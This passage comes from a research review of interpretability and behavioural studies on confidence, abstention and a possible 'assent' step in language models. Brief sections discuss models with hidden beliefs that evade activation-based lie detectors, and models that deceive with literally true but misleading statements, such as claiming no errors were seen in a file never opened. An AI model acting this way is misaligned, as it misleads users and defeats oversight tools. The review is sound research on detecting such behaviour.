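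The dissociation test requires a model's endorsement of a claim to change while the content it represents stays the same. Results from finetuned personas come close to showing that a model can change what it asserts without changing what it represents as true. The personas asserted Darwin's errors fluently, but the probe readings barely changed and the models dropped the claims under pressure. This is useful for honesty training because it suggests that assertion is separable from whatever the probe reads. But the models never came to endorse the claims, so these results can't show that endorsement is separable from content.

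Character training and emergent misalignment made models rely on false claims, but they also changed the weights and rotated the truth direction. At the same layer of Llama, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40 for character training and 0.58 for emergent misalignment. The training may therefore have changed how the models represent the claims as well as whether they accept them. Lampinen's conversations did not change the weights and mostly preserved general knowledge, so they are a better place to look for a separable assent step. One would still need to check that the model could paraphrase the claims about chakras as before, and that it relied on them outside the role.

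On the generality test, probes transfer well between topics in large models, less well between plain text and chat, and poorly to models that hide their beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used their written reasoning to check for those beliefs. All the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A classifier applied to the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

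Even a perfect truth probe would miss some kinds of dishonesty. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a model might say that it saw no errors in a file it never opened. That statement is literally true, so a truth probe should score it as true.

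Truth probes are also badly suited to finding assent because their training data contrasts different claims, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and has no examples of a claim the model is merely considering. A probe for assent would need the same claim in some contexts where the model relies on it and others where it doesn't. The training data could include "London is the capital of France" as a supposition, as a pupil's mistake and as something a trusted source has convinced the model of, with labels based on which river the model later says runs through the French capital. The test cases would need new wordings, because otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting the word "suppose".

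## Confidence in an answer and readiness to commit to it

A model's readiness to stand behind an answer is a better candidate for assent than the answer itself. A quiz contestant who has to pick one of four options may have no idea which is right, so her pick reveals little about what she believes. If she can then keep or withdraw her answer, that choice reveals more, because she will probably keep an answer she thinks is true.

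### Answering first and deciding later

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether models would commit to answers they had already given. The design comes from experiments in which a rat judges which smell dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate call, it saw its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. Later, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to show the answer to an imaginary user or to abstain.

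The four models in the main experiment answered without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions adapted to have four options, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options.

Kumaran mainly compared two measures of confidence. For verbal confidence, the model chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The other measure starts from the probability that the model gave its chosen option when it answered. Models tend to be overconfident by this measure, so Kumaran calibrated it with a number *T*, fitted on separate questions:

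confidence = *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>*y*</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup>

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the logarithm of the probability of option *i*, and *y* is the chosen option. Suppose a model gives 97 per cent to one option and 1 per cent to each of the other three. If *T* is 4, its calibrated confidence in the first option is 51 per cent.

Kumaran then measured how well each kind of confidence predicted two things, using a score called AUROC, which works like the score that von Klinski and colleagues gave their probes. The AUROC for correctness is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly picked answer that the model kept has higher confidence than one it withheld. Again, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decision-truth gap is the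 difference:

gap = AUROC<sub>abstention</sub> − AUROC<sub>correctness</sub>

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's verbal confidence predicted fairly well whether the model would abstain (a score of 0.80) but barely predicted whether it was right (0.53). The table gives the gaps for all four models.

| | Verbal, SimpleQA | Token probability, SimpleQA | Verbal, MMLU-Pro | Token probability, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
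| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The gap was larger for verbal confidence in every case, though only slightly for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The models' decisions were often poor. Gemma 4 withheld 17 per cent of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and 14 per cent of its right ones. GPT-4o did better, withholding 85 per cent of its wrong answers, but it also withheld 65 per cent of its right ones.

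Four models that write out their reasoning gave similar results on four sets of questions. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the gap was −0.08. On the same questions, Qwen 3 got 9 per cent right and kept about 75 per cent of its answers. Token probabilities are a poorer standard of comparison for these models, because the written reasoning has often determined the answer before the model gives it. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both measures were available.

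### Whether a threshold explains the gap

A positive gap could arise even if verbal confidence measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a model's ratings are honest but imperfect estimates of that chance, and it withholds every answer it rates below 60 per cent. The ratings determine its decisions and so predict them perfectly, but they predict correctness less well because some highly rated answers are wrong.

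To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that a fitted line could predict from token probability, which was the best predictor of correctness in the models that didn't reason. The residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the line predicts 70 per cent for an answer that the model rated at 90, the residual is +20. Kumaran argued that if ratings are only noisy estimates of the truth, the residuals should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the ratings also contain a separate readiness to commit, the residuals should predict abstention alone.

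Kumaran removed from the verbal confidence ratings what they shared with token probability. The residuals predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what it shared with the ratings, the residuals predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a signal about commitment that is independent of whether the answer is correct.

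This conclusion is too strong, because the noise in a model's estimates may also affect its decisions. A model that overrates an answer by 20 points will probably also keep it. Its rating errors would then predict which answers it withholds without predicting which are correct, just as the residuals do. So the analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something beyond token probability, but this could be an ordinary, mistaken belief that the answer is right.

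Kumaran also notes that in several cases the residuals' AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that higher residuals tended to go with wrong answers. An estimate of the truth shouldn't behave like this, but the way residuals are calculated could explain it. When a model gives many answers the same confidence rating, those with the lowest token probability have the highest residuals, and they are more often wrong. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at exactly 100 out of 100 for 98.6 per cent of its MMLU-Pro answers. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, so reversing its ranking would give 0.20, and the residuals scored 0.22. This distortion would make residuals worse at predicting abstention, so the finding that they do predict it still stands.

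### Readiness before the decision

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer, before it had seen any prompt about abstaining. At their best layers, a probe predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer scored 0.94, and one predicting whether the answer was right scored 0.66. All the confidence measures combined predicted abstention with a score of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the later decision that was missing from the model's ratings. The results for Gemma 3 were similar (0.95 and 0.64).

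The answers also fell into two groups along the direction that the abstention probe had found. The smaller group contained 15.7 per cent of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3 per cent. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model had a step that either accepted an answer or didn't, but the pattern could also appear before the model had accepted or rejected anything. Whether the model withholds an answer depends mostly on the question and the answer, so activations that represent both could predict the outcome in advance.

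The directions for abstention and correctness were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01), but this is weak evidence that commitment is separate from truth. Most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and Gemma 4's decisions had little to do with correctness anyway. The correctness probe also had to predict whether the answer was right, which the model may not have known. A better comparison would be with a truth probe like Marks and Tegmark's, trained on facts the model does know. If the abstention direction were unrelated to that probe's direction too, the case that readiness to commit differs from taking something to be true would be stronger.

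It is also unclear when the readiness arises. The probe for abstention scored only 0.68 at the end of the question, so Kumaran infers that most of the signal appears after the model has answered. But the end of the question also comes before the list of options, and the model may already be assessing the options as it reads them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found some evidence for this in Gemma 3 (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). Probes predicted almost nothing about the model's confidence before it had read the options, but at the last token before the answer they explained 58 per cent of the variation in calibrated token probability and 39 per cent in verbal confidence. These results leave the order test undecided, because a model could represent each option before assessing it or do both at once.

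### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues designed a four-phase experiment to test whether confidence causes a model's decision to abstain or only predicts it. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA with no way to abstain, so the possibility of abstaining could not have influenced the measure of their confidence.

In the second phase, abstaining was a fifth option. GPT-4o took it for 57 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69 per cent, up from 64 per cent when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the decision as

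*P*(abstain) = σ(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>C</sub> · confidence + β<sub>D</sub> · difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, which also turns a truth probe's score into a probability, and difficulty is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 attempts. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token probability was about 77 per cent. For Gemma 3, the figure was only 38 per cent.

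Confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o abstained as a question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely it matched related Wikipedia text. This suggests that GPT-4o wasn't just abstaining on certain kinds of question where its confidence happened to be low. Adding verbal confidence further improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested, even though it predicted correctness less well than token probability did.

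In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3. For each question, they calculated the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the model's activations for 25 questions where this margin was large, subtracted the average for 25 where it was small, and added the resulting vector to the activations on 500 other questions. Gemma 3 abstained on about 28 per cent of questions without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

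The vector might have changed the model's confidence or the rule the model applied to that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps. They calculated the effect through confidence by multiplying how much steering changes confidence by how much confidence changes abstention, and did the same for the decision rule. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the total effect to confidence and 26.2 per cent to the rule.

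The 67.1 per cent figure is less informative than it seems, because this analysis includes the probability of abstaining in its measure of confidence. Gemma 3 always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A change in "confidence" was therefore nearly a change in the decision itself. The experiment shows that one vector can control abstention over a wide range, but not that the vector represents confidence in an answer.

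Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem by building the steering vector from verbal ratings that the model gave before it could abstain. The vector was the average activation for the 100 highest-rated answers minus the average for the 100 lowest-rated. Kumaran built a second vector from token probabilities in the same way, and removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. Kumaran added each vector to the activations at the end of the prompt that asked whether to keep the answer.

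Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. The vector for token probability also affected abstention, so at least two separable directions influence the decision to abstain. Kumaran didn't try this experiment on Gemma 3, where the two original vectors were too similar to separate usefully.

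Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a selective intervention. Kumaran added the vector only at the last token, so it could not have changed how the model represented the question and answer at earlier tokens. But for the same reason, it may have affected only the model's choice between the letters A and B, which stood for keeping the answer and abstaining. If the vector made the model stop taking its answer to be true, the model should also stop relying on that answer when it has no option to abstain.

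### Changing the threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate silently how likely each answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they would answer.

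The models didn't follow the abstention rule exactly. A model that is 80 per cent confident should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80. GPT-4o switched at about 46, Gemma 3 at 54 and DeepSeek at 76. The wording of the rule also mattered. With the first wording, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain on every question when the threshold was 100.

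Wording had a large effect in the two-phase experiment too. The usual prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o withheld 72 per cent of its SimpleQA answers with this warning and 35 per cent without it, although the answers and their earlier ratings were the same. Removing the warning may just have made the model less cautious, but the warning could also have given it a reason to doubt its answers, if it believed that some questions had no correct option. The explicit thresholds are easier to interpret because they contain no information about whether an answer is right.

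### Doubt in the wording of an answer

A model can also express doubt about an answer it gives. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied whether the doubt a model expresses in its answers matches how much those answers vary. They used another model to score the doubt, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth".

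To measure the variation, they sampled several answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated the semantic entropy,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log *p*<sub>*c*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*. If all ten answers name the same town, *H* is 0, however differently the model words them. If five name one town and five name another, *H* is about 0.69.

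Expressed doubt often matched semantic entropy poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions but only 0.05 on another. The second figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because Llama refused to answer 43 per cent of those questions, and a model that says "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has a semantic entropy of zero. The more worrying cases were false answers that the model stated firmly even though its other attempts gave different answers.

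Ji and colleagues found a direction for expressed doubt by taking a model's average activations on questions it answered with doubt and subtracting its average activations on questions it answered firmly. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others, though all three sets consisted of short factual questions.

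They then added the direction only where a model's semantic entropy exceeded its expressed doubt, and scaled it in proportion to the difference. The table shows the results before and after the intervention, as percentages of all answers, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| | Confident false answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
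| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident false answers became much less common, but correct answers also became slightly less common. Llama 8B's rate of confident false answers fell by about ten percentage points. About seven of those points came from the model giving fewer false answers, and the other three from it expressing doubt about answers that were still false.

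A random vector of similar size also had some effect. On one set of questions, it reduced Llama 8B's confident false answers from 40.2 to 35.2 per cent, while the direction for doubt reduced them to 26.2 per cent. So the direction matters, but disturbing the model in a random direction also makes it less likely to state falsehoods confidently. Kumaran describes no comparison with a random vector in the Gemma 4 experiment, but opposite pushes had opposite effects there, which is some evidence that the result wasn't due to disturbance alone.

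The doubt a model expresses is part of what it asserts, and it can change without changing what the model accepts. The intervention may have made the answers more honest by bringing their wording closer to how unsettled the model was. Ji and colleagues did not test whether the models still relied on the answers they now expressed doubt about, which could have provided evidence about assent.

### Assent, or a policy about what to tell users

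The threshold for giving an answer looks like a policy. Developers can change it with an instruction that contains no evidence about the answer, and it varies widely between models. People also have such policies. A doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis may mention it to a colleague but not yet to the patient, without believing it any less.

What the model compares with this threshold is harder to classify. It seems to include an assessment of the answer that is present before anyone mentions abstaining and is only loosely correlated with whether the answer is correct. Kumaran calls it a commit-readiness state, but it could equally be the model's possibly mistaken opinion of whether the answer is right. Even then, it might be only a degree of confidence, and the lottery puzzle suggests that confidence may not be enough for acceptance.

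Assent should also affect more than what a model tells a user. One could let Gemma 4 answer a question about a country's capital, steer it towards low verbal confidence, and then ask which river runs through the country's capital, with no option to abstain. If it still reasoned from its earlier answer, the steering direction would probably control only what it reports. If it began to use other cities instead, but could still recall the same facts about all of them, the direction would be a much better candidate for assent. Varying the audience would also help, because a model that withholds an answer from a user but relies on it in its private notes is following a policy about what to say.

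All these experiments also concern answers the model produced itself. None tests whether the same readiness to commit determines how a model handles a claim from a user or a document, as a general assent step should. On current evidence, readiness to commit is best understood as confidence combined with a policy for acting on it.

Training that rewards abstaining could succeed just by raising the confidence threshold for answering. The model would then give fewer wrong answers but be no better at recognising which ones were wrong. Rewards for calibrated reports target the model's assessment of its answers, and Kumaran's results suggest that the larger fault is there.

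## The components that decide between answering and abstaining

The first word of a model's reply usually shows whether it will answer (e.g. "Paris") or abstain (e.g. "Unfortunately"). In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this first word to look for the attention heads and MLP sublayers that affect the choice.

They collected 17 tokens that models use to begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token in the vocabulary counts as committing to an answer. For a question *x*, they define the commit-abstain margin as

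Δ(*x*) = *z*<sub>commit</sub>(*x*) − *z*<sub>abstain</sub>(*x*)

where the two terms are the highest logit of any committing token and the highest logit of any abstaining token. If the margin is zero or more, the model counts as committing. This matched what the model went on to do in its full response 97.6 per cent of the time.

In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B answered a question that has no known answer, with a margin of +3.25. A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the best committing token was *e*<sup>3.25</sup>, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining token. Some of the model's later layers had pushed towards abstaining, but they would have had to lower the margin by more than another 3.25 to change the outcome.

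Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is also a sum:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)

*v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the contribution of head or MLP sublayer *k*, and κ covers the token embeddings and fixed biases. A contribution is positive if the component's output favours the committing token over the abstaining one. The sum is valid only if the last rescaling step stays fixed, which Nguyen and colleagues assume.

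In one reported example, the question to Llama 3.2 3B was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin in favor of answering was +7.94. The MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27, while two later MLP sublayers reduced the margin, by 2.29 in layer 21 and 2.73 in layer 27. Without the layer 19 sublayer's contribution, and assuming nothing else changed, the margin would have been −0.33 and the model would narrowly have abstained.

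The benchmark treats this question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but Llama's reply, that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring, seems reasonable. In another example, Ministral 3B read that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats in a Scottish election and was asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. It replied that Labour's had not, which corrects the question's false premise but counts as a failure to abstain. The margin therefore measures whether a model makes some statement, not whether it accepts a particular claim.

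### Finding the circuit

A component can be more important than its own contribution to the margin indicates, because it may also change what later components do. Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiplied the output of each of 72 to 87 promising components per model by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates, not the model's weights, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

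Nguyen and colleagues then continued the training in two ways, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. The gates of irrelevant components opened or closed according to the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only the components that had the same role in at least eight.

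The ten models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The questions included some with no definite answer, some that an accompanying passage didn't answer, and some that needed several documents, one of which was missing. The circuit contained 5.2 per cent of all components in the median model, with a range from 2.0 per cent in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8 per cent in Gemma 3 4B. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88.4 per cent of cases.

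The names of the two roles are misleading. Training opens a component's gate if the component raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and closes it if the reverse is true. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

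### Early commitment and late abstention

On average, the models had a positive margin on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions. Whether a model wrongly answered or rightly abstained, the contributions added up in favour of answering for about the first 80 per cent of its layers. The total then dropped sharply when the model abstained, but when it answered, the total kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through and then fell too little for the model to abstain.

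The commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones, by an average of 14 per cent of the network's depth in Llama 3.1 8B but only 2 per cent in Gemma 3 4B.

The models seem to have been poor at telling which questions they could answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models answered questions they should have abstained on because the late push towards abstaining was too weak. But if that push is generally too weak, it is hard to explain why the models also abstained on about 29 per cent of the questions they could have answered.

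A small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the circuit's contributions supports this. It made the right decision on 81.4 per cent of questions, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right on only about 69 per cent. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. The published figures imply a smaller fall, from 29.6 to about 24.5 per cent, in the share of unanswerable questions that were answered.

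Early commitment followed by late abstention resembles Spinoza's account of belief, in which people accept a claim first and reject it later. Nguyen and colleagues do not draw this comparison, and their results support it only weakly. The committing token may be a word like "According", with which a model can begin an answer without accepting any claim. The same arithmetic would show some components favouring each side in any choice between two words. The order test concerns whether a model represents a claim before accepting it, whereas this study compares the depth of two influences on whether the model answers.

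### Removing the components

A Cartesian might suppose that the commitment-promoting components carry out assent, in which case removing them should probably make the model abstain more. A Spinozan might suppose that the abstention-promoting components carry out rejection. Removing those should then make the model answer questions it had rightly declined, without changing its other decisions. The table shows how often the models changed their decisions, as an average percentage of all questions.

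| Components removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, the models answered much more often, and the margin became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, and in Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. Removing the same number of random components lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average.

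The way the gating assigns roles may explain this. A component that lowers the margin by 0.2 on answerable questions and by 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, because its contribution is higher on the answerable questions. But it would also help the model abstain when it should, and removing it would make the model answer more.

When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the outputs of the commitment-promoting components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered rose from 29.6 to 41.8 per cent. Removing the same components also made the models answer more, so the components' strength can't simply set the level of commitment, let alone assent.

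The result for the abstention-promoting components looks more like what a Spinozan would expect, but it depends on two models. Llama 3.2 3B switched to answering on 52.9 per cent of questions and Phi-4 mini on 44.8 per cent. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2 per cent of decisions switched to answering and 9.5 per cent switched to abstaining, although removing a rejection mechanism should not make a model abstain more.

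So neither kind of component passes the selective intervention test. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't check whether the altered models could still paraphrase the questions or recall related facts. They acknowledge that their list of tokens may miss some ways of abstaining, that the circuit doesn't fully describe what each component does, and that they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as saying that London is the capital of France.

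### Declining by default

Research on unfamiliar names suggests that models tend to decline to answer by default. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's date of birth. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

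They examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each direction by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A direction active on 90 of 100 known names and 5 of 100 unknown names would score 0.85.

The directions that separated the names best were in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the 2B model. Some worked for all four types of name. One, for example, was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men", a misremembered film title.

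Adding this "unknown" direction to the activations made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unknown names, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding a "known" direction made it slightly less likely to decline, and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these could be side effects of a large disturbance. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by altering the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, which made the model decline much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

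Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism, summarised in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026). In the model they studied, a circuit for declining is active by default, and features that indicate a known name suppress it. The mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains. For instance, a model might recognise the name of a medieval duchy, stop declining, and guess a plausible capital.

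This could be consistent with the finding that commitment comes first, though the two seem to conflict. A default is what a model does when nothing indicates that it knows the answer, and it need not act in the earliest layers. The middle layers might check whether a name is familiar while other components raise the logits of possible answers. Later components would then push towards abstaining unless the check had suppressed them, so the model could decline by default even though this push affected its output late.

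The two studies also used different questions. Ferrando and colleagues asked about names the model didn't know, whereas many unanswerable questions concern familiar things, such as Scottish politics. If recognising "Labour" suppresses the default of abstaining, the model may answer even when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Experimenters could test this by putting familiar and obscure names into the same unanswerable questions. If the explanation is right, the late push towards abstaining should be weaker for the familiar names.

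A default of declining doesn't necessarily support Descartes's account, in which people start out undecided, because declining to tell a user something is a matter of assertion rather than belief. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been finetuned to decline. They suggest that finetuning repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising names. The model may therefore have learned the default as a rule for answering users, and it could hold a belief about a duchy's capital while following it.

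The "unknown" direction does not pass the selective intervention test either. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding it disrupts the attention heads that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, so it interferes with recall as well as affecting whether the model answers. A better test would add the direction only at the last token, in layers after those heads, and then check whether the model still relied on the answer it had declined to give.

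### Abstaining for different reasons

Models also decline when a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. Itai and colleagues tested whether these cases have anything in common with declining for lack of knowledge. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the feature that should make a model abstain:

- **Ambiguity:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", with or without "2006" before "film".
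- **Missing knowledge:** a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, or the same question about an invented novel.
- **Values:** a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, or for one on planning a week's meals.

For each type, the direction was the average of the activations for 64 prompts that called for abstention minus the average for their 64 counterparts. In the middle layers of Qwen3 4B, adding this direction made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect.

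The three directions overlapped slightly. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and values, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and values. Random directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even for the pair with the most overlap, less than 4 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

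Even so, steering along the direction for one kind of abstention also affected other kinds. When Itai and colleagues asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen at first reasoned that it could not recall such a character. After they subtracted the values direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained for lack of knowledge but not how often it refused harmful requests. The other two directions each affected all three kinds of abstention.

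A direction based on harmful requests made a model invent an actress, though whether a request is harmful has no bearing on who appeared in a film. That would be odd if these directions controlled a purely epistemic assent step, one that depended only on whether a claim seemed true. More likely, they partly control a general tendency to decline. An assent step could still exist earlier in the model, with its result being one of several influences on that tendency.

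The size of the shared part remains uncertain. Itai and colleagues cite Son and colleagues (2026), who found that refusals based on knowledge and on safety share a dominant common component and differ mainly in late layers. Itai and colleagues' own cosines suggest much less overlap, but they tested only two small models and built their new test prompts the same way as the prompts they had used to find the directions.

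A model can also say it doesn't know something for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In an example from Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3. When the prompt told it to act as a preschool pupil, it replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case in which a model gave wrong answers instead of declining. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions correctly. When each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. An internal feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that what a model represents as correct can differ from what it asserts. It doesn't show whether the model would have relied on the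 right answer elsewhere, so we can't tell whether the model still accepted it.

Goel and colleagues found that the attention heads that normally bring the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably, and that features related to refusing harmful requests were interfering with these heads. They therefore rejected the explanation that the model had selected the right answer as usual and then switched to the wrong one in its last layers. The model instead departed from what it represented as correct while it was selecting an answer.

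### The layer at which an answer settles

Several studies have tried to find the layer at which a model arrives at its answer. They mostly use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four-option multiple-choice questions. They found that the models' ranking of the options changed erratically through the early layers and then settled abruptly. In Qwen3 4B this happened at layer 25 on all four sets of questions. On common-sense questions, the model's accuracy jumped from 26 to 87 per cent at that layer and was 86 per cent at the final layer. Llama 3.1 8B settled at layer 18 of 32 on three of the four sets. Finetuning made the models more accurate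 but did not change the layer at which the ranking settled.

Chance accuracy in the early layers doesn't show that the model was undecided. The logit lens tracked the letters A to D, and the model may have identified the right option before converting it into a letter. This is supported by Goel and colleagues' account of multiple-choice answering, in which attention heads find an option already marked as correct and bring its letter forward. The abrupt change at a fixed layer is roughly what a separate assent step might look like, but it could instead be this conversion. The change was less sharp when the options had roman numerals, which should make little difference to when a model accepts a claim.

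The logit lens sometimes shows one answer ahead in the middle layers and another at the end. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) gives the example "What tastes so good that cats ask for it by name?" The model favoured the truthful reply that cats can't ask for things at an intermediate layer, but favoured "catnip" by the last layer. Several false answers remained competitive throughout, which looks more like competition between answers than like the model accepting a claim and then rejecting it.

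Two of Ranade's other examples are less convincing. One asks whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The correct answer is "no", because a gin and tonic is made with gin, but Ranade treats "yes" as truthful and says that the last layers wrongly overrode it. The late change seems to have corrected a mistake. The other example asks where "Vestfold" was born. The supposedly truthful answer, "Vestfold", was strongest in the earliest layers, so the model may just have been repeating a word from the question.

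Ranade's overall results are better evidence that earlier layers contain useful information. Whether and how TRACE corrects the model's final choice depends on how each possible answer gains or loses support across the layers. It raised one measure of multiple-choice accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points across 15 models and three benchmarks, and no combination of model and benchmark got worse. But TRACE does not always favor earlier layers over later ones. Ranade concludes that neither is reliably more truthful, so the results don't support a fixed sequence of acceptance followed by rejection.

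*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) comes closer to testing how a model responds to a claim it reads. Marín appended a correct or incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then measured how far the answer moved the activations at each layer from their state after the question alone. Correct and incorrect answers moved them by about the same distance, but in directions that grew further apart through the middle layers. In late layers, the models clearly distinguished the two.

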